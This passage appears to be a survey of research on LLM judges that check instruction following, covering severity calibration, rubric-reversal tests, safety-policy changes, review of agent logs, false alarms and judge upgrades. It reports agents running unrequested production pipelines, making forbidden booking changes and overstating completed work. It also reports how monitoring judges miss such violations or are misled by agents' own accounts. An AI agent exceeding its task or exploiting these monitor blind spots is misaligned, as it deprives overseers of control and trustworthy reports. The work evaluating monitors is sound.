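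The ranking of the models depended on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, Llama 3.3 70B complied least often under pressure, falling short in 93.4% of proposals. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied least often, falling short in 98.7%. Each judge ranked a rival company's model last, which could reflect a bias towards its own family or a real difference in what the judges detect. The study can't separate these explanations.

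The prompt had an even larger effect. With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 gave scores below 3 to 8.9% of the proposals it found non-compliant under pressure. With a more sceptical prompt, tried on proposals by five of the seven models, the figure was 87.0%. Depending on the prompt's wording, a developer could report that most failures were minor or that most were clear violations.

In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (July 2026), Apollo Research tested newer judges on the work of coding agents. It planted failures in 2,904 real coding sessions and had 16 models score the failures' severity from 1 to 10. One of the five kinds of failure was not following instructions, which included going beyond the task and ignoring a correction the user made partway through. Apollo told each judge which kind of failure to look for, but not what the planted failure was or where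 it occurred.

The scale measures how much harm a failure could do, from no issue to catastrophic and irreversible damage, so it tests whether scores reflect the importance of a breach, which counting broken constraints does not test. Across all five kinds of failure, the best judge was Claude Opus 4.8, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its scores and the reference scores. Instruction-following failures were the hardest for most judges. Apollo Research does not give separate numbers for them in the text, but reports that a single judge's correlation could vary by about 0.15 between kinds of failure.

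Two cases show how much the judges differed in severity. In the first, the user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data in ways that were hard to reverse. In the second, which concerned exposed credentials, an agent saved a website token that is public by design.

| Judge | Unrequested production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
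| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |

If a developer sent every session with a score of 7 or more to a person for review, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly flag the production run and not the harmless token. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the production run higher than the harmless token, but still below 7, so they would miss it. Lowering the threshold to 5 would let them catch it, but GPT-5.4 would then flag the harmless token too. So the threshold has to be set for each judge, but no threshold would separate the two cases for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

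Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation in the production run but gave it a score of 2, discounting it because the bug fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. Apollo Research often saw Claude models discount violations this way, especially when the work seemed local or internal. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to let an action pass if nobody had explicitly forbidden it, so its scores would not reveal breaches of implied instructions.

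Apollo Research picked these cases to illustrate disagreement, so they are not typical. The reference scores also came from a group of models, which had information about what had been planted and went through several rounds of review. Staff agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but a judge could still do well by sharing the reference models' scoring tendencies. Scores from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed more closely with each other (0.93) than either model's scores did with the reference scores.

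The clearest measurement of how severely judges score comes from school essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges did about equally well on the usual test, correlation with human scores, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same when every score is raised or lowered by the same amount.

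With a pass mark of 600, an essay that people scored 700 would typically get about 730 from the first judge and 511 from the second. In 56% of the whole sample, people passed the essay but Amazon's Nova Lite, another severe judge, failed it. The human scores came from practice websites and may contain errors, but a second set of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, shows the same problem. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

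A developer can correct a judge's severity by having people score a sample of responses and adding the average difference to the judge's later scores. With a sample of 100 essays, this cut Nova Lite's wrongful fails from 56% to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so the judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. The correction also has to be repeated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, so pupils at a school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have appeared to get much worse.

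These figures are for essay quality, and constraints with clear limits probably allow smaller differences in severity. But the method can also be applied to instruction following, with a ladder of responses with known violations as the sample. A developer can use the ladder to find where to put the pass mark, or to find that no suitable mark exists. The judge in the opening example gave 9 to both the compliant response and the one with a single violation, so no correction based on the score alone can separate them.

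## Whether verdicts change when the criterion changes

A judge can reach the right verdict without applying its rubric if its own standards happen to give the same answer. Chen and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and edited the text. An experiment can instead keep the response fixed and change the rubric, so that a judge relying on its own standards will start getting verdicts wrong.

### Reversing one rule

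Suppose a rubric says that a response must cite a source, and a tester changes it to "must not cite a source". The correct verdicts on these two responses swap:

| Response | "Must cite a source" | "Must not cite a source" |
|---|---|---|
| "Honey can give babies botulism, according to the World Health Organization." | Satisfied | Violated |
| "Honey can give babies botulism." | Violated | Satisfied |

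If a test has 50 responses that follow a rule and 50 that violate it, a judge that gets 95 of the 100 right under the original rule should get about 95 right when the rule is reversed. If it keeps applying the original rule, it will get only 5 right. A judge that marks every response as a violation will get 50 right both times. Neither of these last two judges changes any verdicts, so a tester who counts only changes can't tell them apart.

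These two rules are exact opposites, so every response satisfies one and violates the other. Many reversed rules are not exact opposites of the original. For example, "must recommend seeing a doctor" might become "must advise against seeing a doctor". A response that doesn't mention doctors violates both, so a judge that answers "violated" both times is right.

### Reversed rubrics for health conversations

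*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the rubrics for 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the responses, and Mistral 7B wrote the reversed rubrics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the only judge, so the two columns below show its results on two sets of responses.

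| Verdicts under the two rubrics | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

A judge that decided by coin toss would have changed its verdict in half the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B did worse because it nearly always answered "violated". The published counts imply that it found violations in at least 87% of Gemma's responses under the original rubrics and at least 87% under the reversed ones. Many of those verdicts must be wrong if the rubrics were exact opposites, but if the reversals were looser, many responses may really have violated both.

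We can't tell from these results which explanation is right. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed rubrics by hand, but they don't report how many were exact opposites or how many a developer might plausibly use. Reversing a clinician's criterion can easily produce a strange one that requires the judge to reward bad medical advice.

The judge was also weak on the original rubrics. When the researchers kept the rubric and replaced a compliant response with a violating one, the judge changed its verdict correctly in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%. Random guessing would give 25% for each. The models ran at a temperature of 1, which adds random variation, and the study doesn't report repeated verdicts, which would show how much. The test is good evidence against using this small 2024 model for this job, but only weakly supports the claim that judges in general ignore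 their rubrics.

The same study found that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts from the rubric alone, with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88. Bagaria and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of a rubric influences the verdict. The result could also arise because some criteria are harder to meet. For example, a classifier could learn that responses rarely give an exact dose and predict "violated" for every rubric that requires one.

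### Negations and reversed scales

A judge may also fail a reversal test because it mishandles negation. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges on Korean customer-support conversations, with rubrics in Korean and English. Rewriting a requirement as a negation reduced agreement far more for the Korean rubrics than for the English ones. In one case, the judge identified the relevant behaviour but applied the negated rule backwards. Its explanation looked correct, so a developer who read only that would have missed the error.

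According to the study, testers can also count some errors without reference labels. If a judge's verdict changes between two rubrics that mean the same thing, one of the verdicts must be wrong. One must also be wrong if the verdict stays the same between two rubrics that are exact opposites.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the rating scale and left the criterion alone. A rubric with "5 = Excellent" became one with "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the rubric should give a different number for the same assessment, so the researchers subtracted each reversed score from 6 and compared it with the original. They also ran the original rubric twice, because even an unchanged prompt doesn't always produce the same score:

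> effect of reversal = agreement between repeated runs − agreement after reversal

On a set of summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score 86% of the time in repeated runs and 82% of the time after the reversal, a drop of about 4 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 98% of the time in repeated runs and 81% of the time after the reversal, a drop of 17 points. The drop for GPT-4o mini was 25 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations.

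Kim and colleagues fairly conclude that the judges do not purely follow the meaning of the rubric, but the figures also show that the judges mostly did follow it. A judge that ignored the reversal and kept giving the same numbers would match its earlier assessment only when it gave a 3, so it could not reach 82% unless most of its scores were 3s. A reversed scale is odd but clear, and the better judges applied it fairly well.

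### Overall verdicts and the judge's own scores

Testers can look for a mismatch between verdict and rubric without changing the rubric at all. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges compare pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They call the share of variation in the overall verdict that the five scores explain "schematic adherence". To measure it, they find the weights b that best predict the verdict from the scores:

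> predicted verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style
>
> R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average verdict)

Suppose a judge's overall verdicts on four pairs are 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the formula predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4. The verdicts' squared differences from their average, 3, add up to 8. R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, so the judge's scores explain half the variation in its verdicts. The researchers also fitted a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever R² was higher.

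| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues describe the unexplained part as variation with no known cause and conclude that many judges don't apply their rubrics. However, the judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge might sensibly base its verdict on correctness for a programming question and on style for a poem. Because the formula uses the same weights for every question, some of this variation would appear unexplained. Verdicts that the software couldn't read also became ties, which adds noise. Even so, reasonable changes of weight are unlikely to account for 90% of the variation.

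A high R² isn't proof of careful judging either. A judge that forms one general impression and copies it into all five scores will have an R² of 1. Something like this may have happened here, because most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. (Hosking and colleagues saw a milder version in people, who reported extra factual errors in responses that were off topic.)

The measure matters only when the judge itself gives the overall verdict. If code counts the satisfied constraints, the constraint verdicts fully determine the total, though those verdicts may still be wrong.

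### Judges that use their own criteria

Two studies from 2024 suggested that judges rely heavily on their own preferences. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues gave four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same five criteria with no order of priority. On average, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores and 0.114 with their conciseness scores. The researchers then altered one model's responses and had GPT-4o mini judge them. Making the tone sarcastic reduced the model's score by 96%, while getting one important fact wrong in every response reduced it by 13%.

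Most people would probably mind the false fact more, but the judge broke no stated rule. The rubric didn't say which criterion mattered most, and the sarcasm ran through the whole response. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes the general problem. If one response is safer, the other is more concise, and the rubric gives no weights, either choice fits the rubric. Agreement between a judge and a person then shows only that they made the same trade-off, not that the judge applied the rubric correctly. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that forcing a verdict in such cases lets the model decide while making its decision look like a consequence of the rubric.

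Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested whether detailed rubrics bring model judges' scores closer to human scores. GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with human scores at 0.468 when the prompt only named the criterion, such as "logicality", and at 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and every score. The smaller Llama 3 8B gained more, from 0.294 to 0.352, while Phi-3 Medium fell from 0.367 to 0.334. GPT-4 Turbo may not have used the definitions, or they may have matched how it already interpreted the words. Testing which explanation is right requires a definition that departs from the usual meaning.

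Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) used such definitions in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Thirteen judges decided whether messages to a chatbot were safe, first under a standard definition and then under two altered ones. One altered definition counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including requests for neutral information. On 779 messages in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions.

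When the researchers defined only ball sports as unsafe, most judges classified more than 95% of a set of harmless texts correctly. The judges had more trouble when the new rule required them to call harmful messages safe. Most still did so, but the two Claude models and the small Tiny Aya misclassified between 15% and 45% of these messages. Across the tests, GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among those that adapted least.

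The most informative experiment removed the idea of safety from the prompt. When the judges sorted messages into "1" and "2" under the same altered definitions, they changed more than twice as many verdicts as when they were asked about safety. They could therefore understand the definitions better than their safety verdicts suggested, and the word "unsafe" seems to have led them to apply their own standard.

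Changing more verdicts did not always make the judges more accurate, though. With neutral labels, balanced accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.1% under the first altered definition, but only from 54.1% to 55.9% under the second. When the judges assessed chatbots' replies under the second definition, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than chance.

The gap between 5% and 15% may also overstate the judges' failure to adapt. Suppose a judge wrongly calls a neutral question about self-harm unsafe under the standard definition. That verdict is correct under the stricter definition, so the judge should not change it. Such cases may have been common, since balanced accuracy was only 67% to begin with. The prompt also told the judges not to explain their answers, and a judge that first works through the definition might adapt better.

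In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found judges much more responsive to a change of criterion. Five judges applied a strict policy and a lenient one, both covering the same risks, to records of AI agents' actions. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% of the verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5, 59% by GPT-5.6 Sol and 71% by DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the 516 changes across all five judges, 515 went in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe.

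The judges changed their verdicts in the right direction, but they may have changed the wrong number. In the larger sample that Weng and colleagues drew, people's strict and lenient labels differed for half the records. If that was also true of the 200 records in this test, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed too many verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed too few.

It is unclear why the two studies differ. A lenient policy keeps the usual idea of harm and raises the threshold. That may be easier to follow than the first altered definition in Alloula and colleagues' test, which reversed whether whole topics counted as harmful. But their second definition was only a stricter version of the standard one, and the judges did not readily follow it either. Neither study covers ordinary constraints such as length or tone. These conflict less with a model's safety training, so judges might follow changes to them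 more easily.

### Literal and purposive readings

Two judges can both pay attention to a rule and disagree about what it requires. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe during pregnancy, and the rubric says, "The response makes no false claims about ibuprofen." The response gives accurate advice about paracetamol and never mentions ibuprofen. Both judges notice that it doesn't answer the question. One reads the rule literally and passes the response, perhaps mentioning the omission. The other considers the rule's purpose, which is to give the user reliable information about ibuprofen, and fails it.

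Whether a judge reads an instruction literally or by its purpose can change a model's measured failure rate, but not always in the same direction. A literal reading is more lenient here, but it is stricter for a limit of 30 words, because a judge going by the purpose might accept 31 words as short enough. GPT-5 may have been reading the guideline by its purpose when it accepted the agent's handling of the damaged wheelchair as a "claims workflow".

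A tester can check by writing each reading into its own version of the rubric, one that passes a response that doesn't mention ibuprofen and one that fails it. If both judges follow both versions, they disagreed only about the interpretation, and the developer has to decide which interpretation to use. A judge that gives the same verdict under both versions isn't following the rubric on this point.

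### Sensible resistance and inattention

A judge may be right not to follow a changed rubric. If a rubric said that a response must not recommend an ambulance for chest pain, a careful human examiner would suspect a typing error. Alloula and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately made specialised safety judges hard to redirect, and warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead.

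A human examiner who suspected a mistake in the rubric would ask about it. If a judge instead applies a different rule without saying so, the developer gets a verdict on the wrong question. Developers can allow a third answer, such as "the rubric may contain a mistake", and count how often the judge uses it.

A test can also separate an objection from inattention by varying how the rule is reversed. The responses stay the same, half with a citation and half without, and the judge sees each of them under several rubrics:

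| Rubric | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Must cite a source", run again | Measures random variation |
| "Must name where its information comes from" | Checks that rewording alone has no effect |
| "Must not cite a source" | Reverses the rule without explanation |
| "Must not cite a source, because the leaflet lists them on the back" | Makes the reversal reasonable |
| "Must be free of citations" | Reverses the rule without the word "not" |
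| "Answer 1 if the response cites a source and 2 if it doesn't" | Removes any suggestion of good or bad |

A judge that follows the explained reversal but not the unexplained one probably treated the unexplained one as a mistake by the developer. If it follows "free of citations" but not "must not cite", it has trouble with negation. If it sorts the responses correctly into 1 and 2 but fails every reversal, it can find the citations but favors them regardless of the criterion. A judge that also fails to sort the responses has a more basic problem.

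The explanation about the leaflet also makes the rule longer and more noticeable, which might help an inattentive judge. The tester should therefore add an equally long explanation to the original rule as a control.

The first two rows matter because verdicts can change even when the policy's meaning doesn't. Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times and had people confirm that reworded policies kept their meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than repetition did. Rewording changed no more of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts than repetition, which changed about 6%. If reversing a rule changes only a few more verdicts than rewording it, the judge has hardly responded to the new meaning.

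### Testing one clause at a time

In *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pita (2026) proposes a method called "grain calibration" for checking which criteria a model applies when it labels texts for social scientists. The method splits a concept into yes-or-no questions. The model answers each one separately and quotes the passage that supports its answer, and a written rule combines the answers into a label. Researchers can then trace each label to the answers, quotations and rule that produced it.

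*Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) applied the method to a concept from moral psychology, whether a text expresses a concern with authority. The model answered seven questions, and four of the answers entered the rule:

> (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃ → authority

Each symbol stands for a "yes" to one question. A text qualifies if A₃ is true, or if D is true along with A₁ or A₂. When the label is wrong, the researchers can trace the error to a particular answer. They fixed the rule before working with Portuguese texts, so they couldn't adjust it to fit those results.

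The same approach would suit a constraint such as "support the claim with a reliable source". The judge would answer three questions: whether the response names a source, whether that source is reliable, and whether it supports the claim. Code would pass the response only if all three answers were yes. If a tester then replaced "reliable" with "published since 2020", only the second answer should change. A change in the first would show that the judge was not treating the questions separately.

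This also makes it simple to reverse a rule. The judge answers "Does the response cite a source?", and the code decides whether "yes" means satisfied or violated. The judge's prompt doesn't contain "must not", so the judge can't apply the negation backwards or object to the rule, though it can still overlook a citation. Quotations are less useful when the violation is an omission, because the judge can't quote a missing source.

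## Judges on long transcripts and in deployed systems

Most of the judges described so far checked one response against a short list of constraints. In a working product, a judge may have to check responses against a system prompt with dozens of rules, or search an agent's log of several hundred actions for violations. Violations may also be very rare, and a new version may replace the judge at any time.

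### Dozens of rules at once

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge checked 500 conversations against all the rules in one call, and then against each rule in a separate call. One violated rule violates the whole set, so a judge is inconsistent if:

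> verdict on the whole set ≠ strictest verdict on any single rule

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of the conversations when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. In one conversation, a model wrote that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given the full list.

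Some of this growth comes from errors accumulating over many calls. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of conversations under each rule, and the errors are independent, 57 separate calls will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). In that case, the verdict on the whole set could be the correct one. But judges also changed their verdicts on individual rules, which accumulated errors can't explain. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, seeing the full list significantly changed how often the judge found a violation, nearly always by reducing it. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as "Be warm", but all six judges also became more lenient on a rule against pursuing goals the model wasn't given. Without reference labels, we can't tell whether the judges were too lenient with the full list or too strict with single rules.

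Long texts reduce the accuracy of some judges but not others. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges chose between two responses to a long document. The small model Kev-4B chose correctly 78% of the time at about 4,000 tokens and about 58% at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of response length varied by dataset, and that some judges did better with longer responses on one dataset.

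### Reading an agent's log

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, annotators labelled 200 runs by coding agents, and three judges checked the same logs. An agent failed the instruction-following check if it did only part of the task or something unrelated. The table shows each judge's agreement with the majority label, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| Check | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
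|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |
| Read the required files and no others | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
| Left the computing environment intact | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Didn't waste resources | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people least on instruction following. The researchers think this is because the judge must track every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result meets the requirements.

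They attribute most of the near-zero kappas to the rarity of violations, which makes chance agreement very high. This is correct, but it doesn't make the judges reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 98% agreement on the environment check means it disagreed on four of 200 runs. If it had caught one real violation, its kappa would have been about 0.3, so it apparently caught none. The figures for all three judges fit a sample with one real violation, which they all missed. By the same calculation, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged 14 other runs.

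By a similar estimate for instruction following, people found violations in roughly 30 to 50 runs, if most runs complied. Gemini 3 Flash caught at least 70% of these violations but also flagged about 30% of the compliant runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught two violations at most, and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught about five. The benchmark uses Gemini 3 Flash as its judge because that model agreed best with people. Its false alarms mean that the published failure rates for instruction following are probably too high. Some of them may come from the prompt, which told the judge to be strict and gave it a separate list of requirements.

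*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found the same trade-off with customer-service agents that could change bookings and orders. Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations. In 11, the agent made a change when it should have made none, such as cancelling a reservation against policy. In 55, it did everything right.

| Judge | Saw the policy | Forbidden changes missed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
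|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |

The policy hardly affected the two weaker judges. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also marked 73% of the correct conversations as violations. Some of those verdicts may reflect a stricter reading of the policy. The annotators counted a conversation as compliant if the final result obeyed the policy, even if the agent made a mistake and corrected it, whereas a judge might apply the policy to every step. The annotators also found compliance hard to judge, and their agreement was low (kappa of 0.31) even after they had settled on this criterion.

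A simple program compared whether the agent had changed any data with whether the task called for a change. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only two of the correct conversations. It could not have missed a forbidden change, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task didn't call for one. The program also requires knowing in advance whether the task calls for a change, and it can't check whether an expected change was the right one.

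An agent's log also contains the agent's own account of its work, which can mislead a judge. For *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second model reviewed a judge's passing scores that met certain warning rules, and found 143 that the log didn't support. The judge had often mistaken plausible text for completed work. These 143 cases don't give an error rate, because the second model didn't review the other passing scores.

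### Stable verdicts with changing reasons

A developer might run a judge several times and trust a verdict that stays the same. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether the judge's reasons also stayed the same. Shergadwala, who works at the software company Workday, simulated two human resources applications, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements.

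The study classed an instruction as objective if it has a true-or-false answer, such as a word limit or a required phrase, and as subjective if it needs interpretation, such as a constructive tone. It left out conditional instructions because, when there is no action, a judge may be unable to determine whether the condition applied. Four judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small DeepSeek model) checked 320 outputs 90 times each at a temperature of 0.

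The stability of verdicts was the share of runs that gave the same answer. To measure the stability of reasons, software extracted the number, quotation or main claim from each explanation and grouped those that were nearly identical:

> stability of reasons = runs in the largest group / all runs

Verdicts were more than 99% stable on average for both classes of instruction, but reasons varied widely.

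| Instruction | Class | Stability of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Has at most 200 words | Objective | 19% |
| Is valid JSON (performance review) | Objective | 88% |
| Gives at least two project examples | Objective | 96% |
| Feels action-oriented | Subjective | 35% |
| Has a punchy slogan as its headline | Subjective | 83% |

For example, suppose a judge checks a 150-word review against the 200-word limit and counts 138, 155 and 171 words in three runs. Every count is under the limit, so the judge correctly passes the review each time. If the review had 205 words, the same judge might count 185 and wrongly pass it. Shergadwala didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, so the study doesn't show how often such errors happened. But the risk is a good reason not to trust these judges near a word limit, and Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to code.

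Changes in a judge's reasons between runs are less worrying when the instruction is subjective. A career statement can contain several energetic verbs, so if a judge cites "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next, both may be good reasons for the same verdict. The grouping was also strict, so it separated some explanations that differed only in wording.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that the models that agreed most with their own earlier outputs were also more prone to physician-confirmed clinical mistakes.

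### False alarms in a school product

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. Its judges check responses after the fact, and analysts read the flagged ones to decide whether the product needs changing. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the flags were useless. Over six months, the judges flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million checks, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of those flags.

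The team recalibrated 21 judges, each responsible for one kind of failure, in three ways:

- Each judge ran up to five times on a response and flagged it only if every run found a failure.
- The team chose the best model for each judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Many rubrics now required a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the response. For example, three phrases of praise had been enough to count as flattery. The new rubric required at least five, and the praise also had to crowd out the teaching.

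The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases. They used another 570 cases with blatant failures to check that the more lenient judges still caught them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that review confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Blatant failures caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

This is a large improvement for the analysts, but the precision figures are not fully comparable. The first review relied partly on fixed rules, which may have dismissed some real failures, while people reviewed all 88 later flags. The team also measured the judges on the same cases it used to tune them. The results on blatant failures don't show whether the judges catch moderate ones, which the softer rubrics could easily miss. That would be a serious drawback for many constraints, since one forbidden word can violate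 an instruction without dominating the response.

On its own, requiring three failing runs instead of one cut flags by only about 40% for three of the judges, each of which had initially flagged fewer than 2% of the cases. If the flags had been independent random errors, requiring three in a row would have removed almost all of them, so the judges were apparently making the same mistakes each time.

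Five broader judges for instruction following and task adherence didn't improve enough to join the other 21. Even at their best, they flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the test cases, while the median for the other judges was 0.04%. Each had to find and check every relevant instruction in a conversation, including those in long system prompts. A fixed rubric can't list these instructions in advance. Rohlfs and colleagues now think choosing the most important instructions and building a separate judge for each would be better.

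This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that judges apply rules differently when they see many at once, though here the visible problem was too many flags. The team didn't report reviewing those flags, so some may have been correct. The set of blatant failures had no cases designed to test instruction following, so it can't show how many violations these five judges would catch.

### How rare violations lower precision

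In benchmarks of ordinary responses, the main problem was usually missed violations. At MagicSchool it was false alarms. The same judge can have both problems, because precision falls as violations become rarer, as in the earlier VIFBench example:

> precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is the share of violations the judge catches, f is the share of compliant responses it wrongly flags, and p is the share of responses that contain a violation. The table uses the rough estimates for Gemini 3 Pro on IF-RewardBench, r = 0.60 and f = 0.05, for 10,000 responses, each assumed to have one constraint.

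| Share of responses with a violation | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,500 | 1,000 | 375 | 80% |
| 1% | 60 | 40 | 495 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 500 | 1% |

The judge misses 40% of the violations in every row. In the first row, a tester would notice the 1,000 misses. In the last row, an analyst would see six real violations among about 506 flags and might stop reading them. Catching all ten violations would hardly help, because precision would still be only 2%. To reach 50% precision while still catching only six, the judge would have to wrongly flag 0.06% of compliant responses instead of 5%.

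Whether missed violations or false alarms matter more depends on what happens after a flag. MagicSchool uses judges to find problems in its product's design, which are likely to recur, so the team can tolerate missing some instances. If an agent might delete a customer's data, a developer may prefer having someone dismiss 100 false alarms to missing one deletion. Severity scores can help reviewers decide which flags to read first, although Apollo Research's tests suggest that each judge needs its own threshold.

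*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) recommends evaluating a judge by its precision rather than by how many errors it finds. One judge in the study found every error by calling every claim unsupported. But a precise judge can still miss most violations, so developers need both figures, along with an estimate of how common violations are in their own data.

### Replacing one judge with another

When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to spend time establishing that the judge, rather than worse responses, had caused the drop.

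Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied such replacements by having old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The models judged the proposals' quality, not whether they followed instructions. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Its last column shows how much more the top 30% of proposals changed between versions than between two runs of the same version.

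| Replacement | Average shift | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Change beyond repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average shift is a poor measure of what changed. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its scores had become almost useless, although its explanations were still specific to each proposal and it still listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones.

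Zhang and Yang suggest checking for these problems with a fixed set of test cases before using a new version. Theirs had 48 proposals, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed, and the check took about 200 calls. It asks three questions in order:

1. Does one score make up more than half of all scores, or do sound and flawed cases now score nearly the same? If so, the developer should not use the new judge.
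2. Do the two versions rank the cases more differently than repeat runs of either version do? If so, the developer should rescore old responses with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Do more than 10% of cases move across the pass mark? If so, the developer should adjust the scores.

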